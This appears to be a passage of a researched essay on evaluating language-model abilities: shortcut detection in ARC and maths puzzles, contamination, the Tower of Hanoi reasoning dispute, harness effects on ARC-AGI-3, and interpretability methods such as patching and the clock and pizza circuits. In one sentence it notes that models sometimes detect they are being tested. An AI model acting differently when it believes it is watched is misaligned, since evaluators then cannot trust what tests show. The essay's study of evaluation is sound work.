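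In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned a popular set of school maths word problems into templates, so that they could change the names and numbers but keep the reasoning the same. Accuracy varied between versions of the same problem and generally fell when the numbers changed. The researchers also added irrelevant details. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* quotes a problem in which Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but a system that habitually uses every number it reads will subtract the 5 and answer 185, as some models did. Such details reduced accuracy by up to 65%, though by much less for o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning.

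All these results are for models from 2024 or earlier, and they aren't good estimates of what current systems would score. The best evidence on newer models comes from similar experiments with grid puzzles.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to measure a humanlike ability to reason with basic concepts such as objects, number and containment. In late 2024, a preliminary version of OpenAI's o3 scored up to 88% on them.

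*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced simpler puzzles of the same kind, with 480 test grids in total. Each puzzle was built around one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "top and bottom". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) reported that GPT-4 did much worse than people on these puzzles, and that a version that took images as input did worse still. By 2025, o3 was level with people or slightly ahead on text versions of the puzzles. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether o3 was using the concepts the puzzles were about.

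They asked o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to state the rule as well as produce the grid. The models received each grid as an array of digits from 0 to 9, with one digit for each colour. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into three groups: intended rules used the concept the puzzle's designer had in mind, unintended rules fitted all the example pairs in some other way, and incorrect rules didn't fit them. The researchers compared the models' rules with rules that people had written for the same puzzles in an earlier study.

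In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude stated that rule. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the number that stood for each colour, and remove the first two. The sizes and colour numbers happened to make this rule work for all the examples, but it gave the wrong answer on the test grid. In another puzzle, the solver has to pick the middle colour. Claude's rule was to find the least common values in the grid and return the second smallest. This rule also worked by coincidence, but its answer was right, so an evaluator who marked only the grids would have given Claude full credit.

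These are the results when the models worked from text and could run Python code. The last four columns divide the correct answers by the kind of rule that came with them.

| | Right answers | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
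| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's right answers came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7% of people's, or 9% excluding the human rules that nobody could classify. Accuracy also gave a misleading comparison between models. o3 and Claude each stated the intended rule on about 57% of the grids, including those they answered wrongly, even though o3's accuracy was 20 points higher. Only about four of those points arose because Claude gave correct grids in the wrong format.

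The comparison with people isn't quite fair, because people saw coloured pictures and couldn't have used the digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that others had taken high scores on the digit version as evidence of humanlike abstraction.

Some of the unintended rules may also be general. In one puzzle about containment, Gemini identified the empty cells outside a shape by checking whether they connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers counted this as a substitute for the concept of "outside", but it is a standard definition of the outside of a closed shape, and it works for shapes of any size. So the 20.9% for o3 measures how often its rules differed from the designers' rules, and only some of the differing rules are shortcuts.

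The method also assumes that the model used the rule it stated. The stated rules matched the models' own grids, including wrong ones, in 92% to 98% of cases, but a rule can match a grid without having produced it. When the researchers ran 48 of the tests three times, each model's rule stayed in the same category across all three runs in only about 55% of cases, so a model may have no single procedure for a given puzzle.

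Marking only the answers made the models look better at abstraction than they were when they worked from text, but worse when they worked from images. With images, even using Python, o3 produced only 29.2% of the grids correctly but stated the intended rule for 40.0%. The figures were 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini, and 6.9% and 14.4% for Claude. The models often misread the size of the grid or put objects slightly out of place.

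The rules about colour codes suggested another experiment. The digits that stand for colours are arbitrary, so replacing them with symbols (! for 0, ? for 1, and so on) should make no difference to a system that is reasoning about shapes. In a preliminary test on two sets of ARC puzzles, the accuracy of GPT-5.2, a newer OpenAI model, fell from 77% to 63% on the older set and from 22.5% to 17% on the newer, harder one after the switch to symbols. A second run gave similar drops. Beger and colleagues think that GPT-5.2 has become too closely fitted to the usual digits through training on ARC puzzles. That seems likely, but the test did not control for another possible cause. Strings of punctuation may split into tokens differently from strings of digits, which could make the grid harder to read.

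A larger successor looks for shortcuts without asking for rules at all. Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, wrote a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts, and used it to make 1,600 new ones with ten test grids each. A rule that works by coincidence might get one or two grids right, but it is unlikely to get all ten. The best of the models they tried, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of puzzles and all ten in only 23%. (They tested only models whose weights are public, so the leading commercial systems may do better.)

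Shortcuts may not explain the other 70%, because a model that has the right rule but a 10% chance of a slip on each grid would get all ten right only 35% of the time. A perfect set of ten is good evidence against a coincidental rule, but a set with one or two mistakes could come from either a bad rule or careless drawing.

Another result does point to partial rules. When Mondorf and colleagues trained a small network from scratch on the three example pairs in each puzzle, it solved all ten grids in 2% of puzzles. With 24 examples per puzzle, it did so in 58%. This improvement would be expected if the network had been learning rules that fit the first three examples by chance, because more examples rule out more of those rules.

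### Methods from research on infants and animals

Babies and animals can't explain how they solved a problem, so the psychologists who study them have had to become good at designing controls. Michael Frank, Anna Ivanova, and Sunayana Rane and colleagues have each argued that people who evaluate language models should learn from these psychologists.

Rane and colleagues use the example of transitive inference, which means working out that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C. In a standard animal experiment, the animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E, with food for each right choice. Testing it on A against E would be useless, because A has always earned food and E never has, so an animal that simply prefers whatever has earned more food will choose A. B against D is a better test. Each has earned food in one of its two pairings, so an animal that only counts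 rewards should have no preference, whereas an animal that has worked out the order will choose B. This test still doesn't fully rule out a shortcut, because B has often appeared next to A, and some psychologists have proposed that B gains value by association, which would also lead the animal to choose it.

Research on infants shows how long it can take to find such gaps. In a 2007 study, babies watched a puppet try to climb a hill while one character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies then nearly always reached for the helper. The researchers ran controls for other explanations, such as a preference for upward movement. Five years later, a second group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top after being helped, but had not bounced in the other scene. When the climber bounced in both scenes, babies chose each character about half the time. The original team replied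 in 2015 that the second group's changes to the puppet show had made the climber's goal harder to see. In 2024, a replication in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell points out that exchanges like this are common in psychology but rare in AI research, where conferences tend to reject follow-up studies for lacking novelty.

Animals' errors can reveal which mechanism they are using, as children's errors in subtraction did. Alex Taylor and colleagues (2022) call the search for such errors signature testing. For example, when people and many animals judge quantities at a glance, they confuse 18 with 20 far more often than 2 with 4, because their accuracy depends on the ratio between the numbers. Someone who counts doesn't show this pattern. The mistakes that models made on HANS were also signatures of this kind.

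*Embers of Autoregression*, a 2023 study, applied this kind of test to GPT-4. A system that has learned to predict the next token should do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood is irrelevant. One task was decoding a cipher that shifts each letter along the alphabet. GPT-4 got 51% right when the decoded sentence was likely and 13% when it was unlikely, whereas a program that shifts letters would do equally well on both. In 2024, the same researchers reported that o1 was much more accurate overall but still did better on likely answers, and used fewer reasoning tokens to reach them.

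### When the test is in the training data

Recall is a shortcut that works on any test the system has already seen. Published tests end up on the internet, and language models train on much of it. Researchers call this problem contamination. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did very well on programming problems from before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. A sharp drop at exactly that date is hard to explain without contamination, although the later problems could have been harder.

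A system can answer a question without having seen that exact question, by filling in the answer from many similar ones in its training data. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls this approximate retrieval. Searching the training data for copies of a test won't detect it, and outside evaluators usually can't search that data.

The usual remedy for contamination is to write new questions. Mondorf and colleagues found that their models averaged 54% on the original ConceptARC puzzles, which have been public since 2023, and 31% on the new ones. They say that contamination could explain some of the difference, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the solver must show the count as stripes drawn over the grid, while the old ones usually required a separate bar. Measuring contamination properly requires old and new questions of equal difficulty,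 and the simplest way to check their difficulty is to give both sets to people.

Once a test for shortcuts such as HANS is public, developers can train systems on it or on similar examples. After such retraining, BERT did very well on HANS but still failed on closely related sentences. A high score on a well-known test is therefore weaker evidence against a shortcut than the same score was when the test first appeared.

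### What passing these tests rules out

Passing these tests rules out only the shortcuts that someone thought to test for. The 1904 inquiry correctly found that Hans didn't depend on signals from his trainer, but it mistakenly concluded that he could do arithmetic.

In one ConceptARC puzzle, the solver has to find the shape at the bottom of a stack of overlapping shapes. Claude's rule was to choose the colour that filled the smallest fraction of the rectangle around it, which makes some sense because other shapes cover parts of the bottom one. Beger and colleagues found that the rule fits all the examples and would give the right answer on every test grid for that puzzle. A grid with a sparse shape on top would expose the rule, but researchers would have to suspect the rule before they thought of drawing that grid. In this case they could suspect it only because Claude had stated it.

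Passing many varied tests is still some evidence against a shortcut, because fewer simple procedures can give right answers in every condition as the conditions become more varied. A single shortcut would have to work for arithmetic in base 9, analogies in a rearranged alphabet and word problems with irrelevant details. The evidence is strongest when people who doubt that the system has the ability design the tests, and when the system's developers haven't seen them. Models sometimes detect that they are being tested, so even varied tests may not show how they behave in ordinary use.

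## What a failed test shows about ability

A system that fails a test may lack the ability being tested, or something else may have caused the failure. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2026) call the mistake of overlooking the second possibility "auxiliary oversight". They argue that researchers who suspect a model of succeeding through shortcuts often assume that its failures show a lack of ability. They describe three kinds of auxiliary factor that can make a system fail even though it has the ability.

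A test-taker can have an ability and still fail because of a task demand, which is something the test requires besides that ability. Task demands can be heavier for one test-taker than for another. In 2022, Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people did better than language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in sentences with nested clauses. But the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received none. Andrew Lampinen then gave models a prompt with a few examples, and the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had seen.

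A model may also fail a test because it has too little computation available, just as a student may fail to solve a problem in her head but succeed with pen and paper. If a model has to answer immediately, a single pass through its layers isn't enough for many problems that need a series of steps. Millière and Rathkopf illustrate this with an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing before it answers. They gave it a sentence about someone who puts glow sticks in mason jars and has to get larger jars because the "____" were too big. After a few rounds of processing the model preferred "jars", but after more rounds it preferred the correct answer, "glow sticks". One example doesn't prove much, but the model's developers also found that its scores on reasoning tests rose with the number of rounds.

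The last is interference, where a network contains a mechanism that would give the right answer but another process overrides it. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on addition in which the numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock. The network memorised sums and also developed a general procedure, but the memorised answers kept causing errors on new sums until further training removed the memorisation. An evaluator who tested the network before then would have seen it fail even though it already contained a general method. A method that keeps being overridden may contribute little to the network's behaviour, but the failures don't show that it is missing.

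### Two ways to test grammar

An evaluator can test whether a model tracks subject-verb agreement by showing it two sentences, "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied", and asking it to answer 1 or 2 for the better one. Researchers call this metalinguistic prompting because the model has to make a judgement about language.

Researchers can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences, without asking it a question. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. If the model gives "has" a probability of 2% after "Every child" and "have" 0.01%, and gives "studied" the same probability after either, the first sentence is 200 times as probable as the second. The model passes if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

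Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy (2023) found that prompting language models for judgements gave worse results than directly comparing the probabilities the models assigned. Hu and Michael Frank (2024) also found that direct comparison often gave better results, and that the extra demands of prompting lowered scores most in smaller models.

The direct comparison is better evidence of competence at agreement. To answer the prompt, a model must understand the question, connect its judgement to a numeral, and avoid bias towards either numeral. Making verbs agree with subjects requires none of this, and young children speak grammatically long before they can say which of two sentences is better. Prompting meets Millière and Rathkopf's two conditions for an auxiliary demand, because it lowers the score and requires a skill that is conceptually separate from the one under test.

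Factors other than grammatical ability also affect the probabilities a model assigns. "Have" is more common than "has", so a good test also needs pairs like "All children have studied" and "All children has studied". A model that simply favoured the more common word would then get only half the pairs right. Even a perfect score wouldn't reveal the mechanism, because a table of which words tend to follow which would also rank "child has" above "child have". Sentences that separate the subject from its verb are a better test of whether the model relies on adjacent words.

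The choice of measure also depends on the ability being tested. If an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot can mark a pupil's grammar, a model that fails when prompted for explicit judgements has failed at a relevant task, because marking requires such judgements.

### Apple's puzzles

The best-known recent dispute about a failed test began in June 2025, when *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reported a "collapse" in models that write out their reasoning. The researchers used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces without changing the rules.

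In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The solver may move only one disk at a time and may never place a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat held two people for puzzles with up to three pairs and three people for larger ones. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of red and blue checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

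The models had to list every move, and a program checked the lists. Shojaee and colleagues analysed 25 attempts per model at each puzzle size. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to almost zero beyond some size. For the Tower of Hanoi the collapse began at seven or eight disks, and for River Crossing it mostly came at three pairs, which takes only 11 crossings. The reasoning traces grew longer as the puzzles got harder, then shortened near the point of collapse, even though the models were mostly well below their output limit of 64,000 tokens. Putting the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

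A collapse like this can happen without any change in how the solver works. Suppose a solver knows the right procedure and gets each move right 99% of the time. It will complete five disks without a mistake in 73% of attempts, eight disks in 8%, and ten disks in about 1 in 29,000. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a small, steady error rate can make the success rate drop sharply. Many people who know the procedure would also make a mistake in the 1,023 moves that ten disks require.

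Some results from Shojaee and colleagues at Apple don't fit a steady rate of slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but its first mistake with twelve came before move 50. If the rate were steady, the first mistake should come at about the same point in both. The team also ran one model, DeepSeek-R1, without randomness in choosing tokens, and it still collapsed at eight disks. This shows that random choice wasn't the main source of the errors, though the network's own calculations could still have gone wrong at some steps.

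### Impossible crossings, long answers and programs

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment he credits mostly to the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people, so Shojaee and colleagues at Apple had marked models as failing when they didn't solve impossible puzzles. They removed these puzzles from a revised version of their paper, but noted that the models had mostly been failing from three pairs onward, and the three-pair puzzle is solvable.

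Lawsen also argued that the models were reaching their output token limit. At ten tokens per move, twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen take about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the models were already failing at eight disks, which take only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that the models were stopping before they reached the limit. He cited someone else's replication, in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. However, a model that stops early should leave a short list of correct moves, and Apple's checker typically found a mistake at around move 40 of the 255 needed for eight disks.

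His remaining objection was that listing moves is the wrong test. He asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to write a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The models could therefore produce the right procedure, but they may have remembered the program rather than worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues gave this possibility as a reason for not allowing tools.

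Lawsen's result also suggests why including the algorithm in Apple's prompt made no difference. If a model could already produce the procedure, supplying it would not help. Shojaee and colleagues also supplied the algorithm for the checkers puzzle, whose solution is probably less familiar, and again saw no improvement. Both results suggest that the difficulty was in carrying out the steps rather than finding them.

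### Follow-up experiments

If long answers caused the failures, asking for short ones should have prevented them. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size, the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two instances of the model took turns, they began to struggle at four disks, and often moved the same disks back and forth indefinitely without breaking a rule.

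The same researchers repeated the River Crossing test using only solvable puzzles. Gemini succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. This is easier than it sounds, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across one pair at a time, repeating a single routine for 197 crossings. The model had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. It did well on puzzles with two-person boats, which the models Apple tested had mostly failed with three pairs. So Apple's River Crossing results don't show a limit that all reasoning models shared, even in 2025.

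Another possible explanation is that models lose track of where the disks are. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) tested this by letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 move one disk at a time. Software blocked illegal moves and showed the new position after each legal one. Both models ran without their reasoning modes, and their success rates collapsed with fewer disks than when they wrote out the whole solution at once. They kept returning to earlier positions, and with eight disks, about 40% of the time they repeated a sequence of moves they had already tried.

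Su and colleagues' evidence doesn't establish their conclusion that the models were following fixed patterns instead of reasoning. A solver that follows the correct procedure also makes the same move whenever it is in the same position, so a fixed pattern isn't by itself a sign that reasoning is absent. The loops do show that the models made poor use of the record of their mistakes. Su and colleagues ran each condition only once, so even the sizes at which the models collapsed are uncertain.

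Only part of Apple's claim holds up. Several models available in 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long sequence of moves, and neither a limit on output nor ignorance of the algorithm explains this well. The results don't establish that the models had no general procedure for the puzzles, and they would be a poor guide to how current models perform.

### One model with two scores

A more recent case is ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games from the ARC Prize Foundation, the nonprofit François Chollet co-founded. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on these games in one test and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

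The tests used different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it each new state of the game, carries out its moves, and controls what it can see of its earlier work. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and summarises the record when it gets too long. The scores at each setting for how much the model reasons were:

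| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The model was the same in every row, so the scores in both columns measure the model and harness together.

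ARC Prize publishes both scores because the Standard harness compares models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The higher score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game, because the lower one also depends on how well the model chooses its notes. People playing the games can remember what they were thinking a move ago. But ARC Prize believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games using the Standard harness. Choosing good notes isn't an auxiliary demand if it is part of the ability being tested.

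Mixing the two columns leads to bad comparisons. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points this out and admits that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison.

### Which excuses to accept

Once evaluators accept that a failure can have an auxiliary cause, they can excuse any failure. Someone who is sure that a model has an ability can blame the prompt, then the output limit, then the harness. Millière and Rathkopf's definition of competence doesn't prevent this. They define it as the capacity to meet a standard under fair testing conditions, and fair conditions as those in which auxiliary factors don't get in the way. A defender of the model can always claim that the conditions weren't fair. (In an earlier draft, Millière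 and Rathkopf had written "ideal conditions", which is looser still. The published version explicitly excludes conditions in which a system succeeds by luck.)

An excuse for a failed test is acceptable only if it predicts when the failure will disappear, and if a system without the ability would still fail under the same change. The two adding programs with three-digit displays both report an error for 640 + 720, and the small display could be blamed in either case. When each is fitted with a four-digit display, the carrying program prints 1,360, but the table program still reports an error.

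OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a test that supported an excuse for a model's poor score. When GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the benchmark's games, OpenAI's researchers noticed that the harness deleted the model's reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. If these deletions were causing the failures, keeping the reasoning and summarising the record should raise the score. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI was testing its own product on published games, but ARC Prize's later results for Astra on unpublished games show an effect in the same direction.

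Missing memory explains only the part of Sol's failure that went away when its memory was restored. Even then, Sol scored below the average human tester, who OpenAI estimates scored 48% on the same games. If output limits explained the failures on the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini should have been able to solve eight disks when it gave its moves a few at a time, but it still couldn't.

What the change adds also matters. A new display with a calculator inside would let the table program pass, but that pass would not be evidence about the table. Similarly, The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-built harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Much of the ability to play the known game must have been in the harness. Chollet, as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6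 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, sensibly rules out harnesses that contain knowledge of the benchmark but allows general settings available to every customer, provided that testers report them.

It is harder to tell whether help removes an obstacle or supplies part of the ability when the help does part of the task. GPT-4 solved analogies in made-up alphabets when it could use code to count positions. That is what we would expect if it had only been bad at counting, but whether the code just removed an obstacle depends on whether counting is part of forming analogies. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from parts of the system that contribute nothing to its successes. Answering that requires knowing something about the parts, and so does testing whether a failure comes from interference between mechanisms. If it does, the failures should stop when someone disables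 the interfering process, which an evaluator can't do by changing the questions.

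## Experiments that look inside the network

Someone who has a network's weights can disable part of it, or change a number halfway through a calculation, and see what happens to the answer. It is hard to know which numbers to change, because a large model computes thousands of them in each layer and none has a label such as "sum so far". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out a network's algorithms from its internals, rely mainly on probing, activation patching and circuit tracing.

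### Reading a quantity from the activations

A probe is a small program that predicts some quantity from a network's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model keeps track of the month in questions like "What month is six months after August?" She runs the model on a few hundred such questions, records the activations at one layer, and fits a simple formula that predicts the month from them. If the formula is usually right on new questions, the activations at that layer contain the month in a form the formula can extract.

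Barez and colleagues describe 2016 to 2019 as the years when this work flourished. Researchers probed for syntactic categories, the roles of words in a sentence, and sentence length, and found a great deal of information in the activations.

A probe can read information that the network doesn't use. The table program from earlier holds 47 and 38 in memory while it finds the right row and column. A flexible enough probe could learn to work out for itself, from those two numbers, whether the sum needs a carry. It would be right every time, even though the program never carries.

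Researchers therefore prefer simple probes, which can't compute much themselves. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed also checking whether the same kind of probe can learn arbitrary labels. If it learns them nearly as well as the real ones, its success with the real labels is weak evidence about the network. But even a probe that passes this check can't show that later layers use the information.

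### Replacing an activation

In activation patching, a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model that Meta released in 2024.

Researchers might start with the question "What month is two months after April?", whose answer is June. They also run the model on "six months after October" and save the part of the activations that they think holds the starting month. Then they run the first question again, overwrite the corresponding part with the saved values, and let the model finish. If that part holds the starting month, and later layers use it, the model should now answer December, which is two months after October. If the model still answers June, overwriting the values had no effect on its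 answer.

To find the right part, Feucht and colleagues used a search procedure that adjusts which combination of activations to swap until the swaps give the predicted answers. They then tested that combination on other pairs of questions. Just before one step in layer 18 of the model, swapping the starting month gave the predicted answer more than 95% of the time. Just after that step, the success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, which suggests that the model had by then combined the month with the number of months to add.

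Ablation and steering are cruder interventions. Ablation sets an activation to zero to test whether the network needs it for a task. Steering strengthens an activation to see what it promotes. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) uses a steering experiment to explain why correlation isn't enough to show that a network represents something. Researchers at Anthropic found a pattern of activation in Claude 3 Sonnet that was strongest when the input concerned the Golden Gate Bridge, whether in English, in another language or in a picture. When they held the pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

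The experiment shows that later layers respond to the pattern. It is weaker evidence about what the pattern does at normal strength, because values ten times too high never occur in ordinary use. Patching has an advantage here because the values it inserts come from real runs of the model.

### Tracing a circuit

Patching works best when the researcher already has a hypothesis about what a network computes. Circuit tracing, which Anthropic published in 2025, helps researchers form one. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so the researchers first train a substitute for parts of the network, built from units called features that respond to something narrower, such as a place or a kind of number. They then run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. This gives a diagram with very many arrows, so they remove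 the weak ones and group similar features together. The simplified diagram shows a proposed path from the question to the answer.

One of their prompts asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The diagram had a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", and a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". To test the path through Texas, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". Keller and Eisenmann count such circuits as evidence that language models carry out symbolic reasoning in several steps.

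The diagram describes the substitute network, and only for one prompt. It is evidence about the original model because of the test on that model.

### Two ways to add on a clock face

The best-known case of networks that behave alike but seem to work differently comes from modular addition, in which numbers wrap around. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 8 + 7 is 3.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out how the small network mentioned earlier, which memorised sums before it developed a general procedure, does this with a dial of 113 numbers. Other researchers later named the procedure the "clock" method. On a 12-hour dial, it works as follows.

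Each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240° and 7 is at 210°. The network stores each number as a point on a circle, given by the cosine and sine of its angle. For 8 these are −0.5 and −0.866, and for 7 they are −0.866 and −0.5. It then uses two identities from school trigonometry to find the point for the sum of the angles:

- cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.433 − 0.433 = 0
- sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = 0.75 + 0.25 = 1

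The point (0, 1) is at 90°, which is 3 on the dial. Finally, the network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the computed point. The answer 3 scores 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

On a single dial with 113 numbers, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the numbers next to it (1 compared with 0.998). The network avoids this problem by using five dials at once. A step from one number to the next covers 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 of the 113 positions, depending on the dial. If all five dials count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and the numbers next to it each score about −2.

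Nanda and colleagues had good evidence for this account. Removing any one of the five dials from the network's output scores made its performance worse, while removing everything except the five improved it, reducing the error measure by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main processing step with the trigonometric formulas they had fitted, without losing any accuracy. A probe alone could have found the circles, but it couldn't have shown that the rest of the network's activity was unnecessary.

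Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) then trained similar networks on a dial of 59 numbers and reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some of them use another method. The "pizza" method starts with the same two points on the circle but averages them instead of multiplying their coordinates. For 8 and 7, the average is (−0.683, −0.683), a point inside the circle at 225°, which is half of 240° + 210°.

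Halving loses some information. The average for 1 + 2, which also makes 3, is at 45°, on the opposite side of the centre. But every pair that makes 3 has its average somewhere on the line through the centre at 45° and 225°. Pairs that make 4 have their averages on a line 15 degrees further round, and so on for each answer. The network therefore only has to find the line closest to the average, which is like finding the right pair of opposite slices in a thinly sliced pizza.

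It can do this by taking absolute values, which are the same for a point and its opposite. In a simple version that Zhong and colleagues describe, the horizontal result is |−0.683| − |−0.683| = 0. A similar calculation along the diagonals gives a vertical result of 0.966. The point (0, 0.966) is in the same direction as the clock's (0, 1), so the answer is again 3, with a slightly lower score.

The score falls as the two numbers get further apart on the dial, because their average moves towards the centre:

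| Sum on a 12-hour dial | Clock score for the right answer | Pizza score for the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 + 7 = 3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 12 + 3 = 3 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 11 + 4 = 3 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 8 + 2 = 10 | 1 | 0 |

Numbers on opposite sides of a circle, such as 8 and 2, average to its exact centre, so the pizza method can't add them using only one circle. The networks get around this by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite.

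### How the researchers told them apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two networks in detail. Both give the right sum for all 3,481 pairs of numbers, so an evaluator who looked only at the answers would find no difference between them.

If a network uses the pizza method, the distance between the two numbers should explain most of the variation in the right answer's score. Zhong and colleagues first measured how much of this variation remains among pairs the same distance apart, on a scale from 0 to 1. The result was 0.17 for one network and 0.85 for the other.

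The second measure needed access to the internals. In the pizza method, the same small change to either number's point has the same effect, because the network only uses the average of the two points. In the clock method, the effects generally differ, because the network multiplies the coordinates of one point by those of the other. The similarity between the two effects was 99% in the first network and 33% in the second.

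They also removed all but one of the first network's circles. Its accuracy dropped to 33%, and it failed completely for pairs at certain distances, as the pizza method predicts. The pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the remaining circle's scores, and the clock formula for 75%.

An evaluator with grey-box access to the scores could have seen a difference, but would have needed to know what to look for. Zhong and colleagues got that idea from studying the network's internals.

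Zhong and colleagues found that a small design change, varying the strength of attention, was enough to switch a network from one method to the other. Attention is the part of a language model that lets one token draw on information from another. Networks with strong attention tended to use the clock and those with weak attention the pizza, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. Many networks used neither method. Only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy on held-out sums stored the numbers on circles at all, and Zhong and colleagues didn't work out what the others were doing.

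Other researchers dispute whether these are two different methods. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded one clock network and one pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and examined the inputs to the networks' neurons. The inputs formed a filled disc in both networks, as they should if a network adds the two points together, whereas the clock method should give only the rim. They found the same in hundreds of networks they trained, and concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

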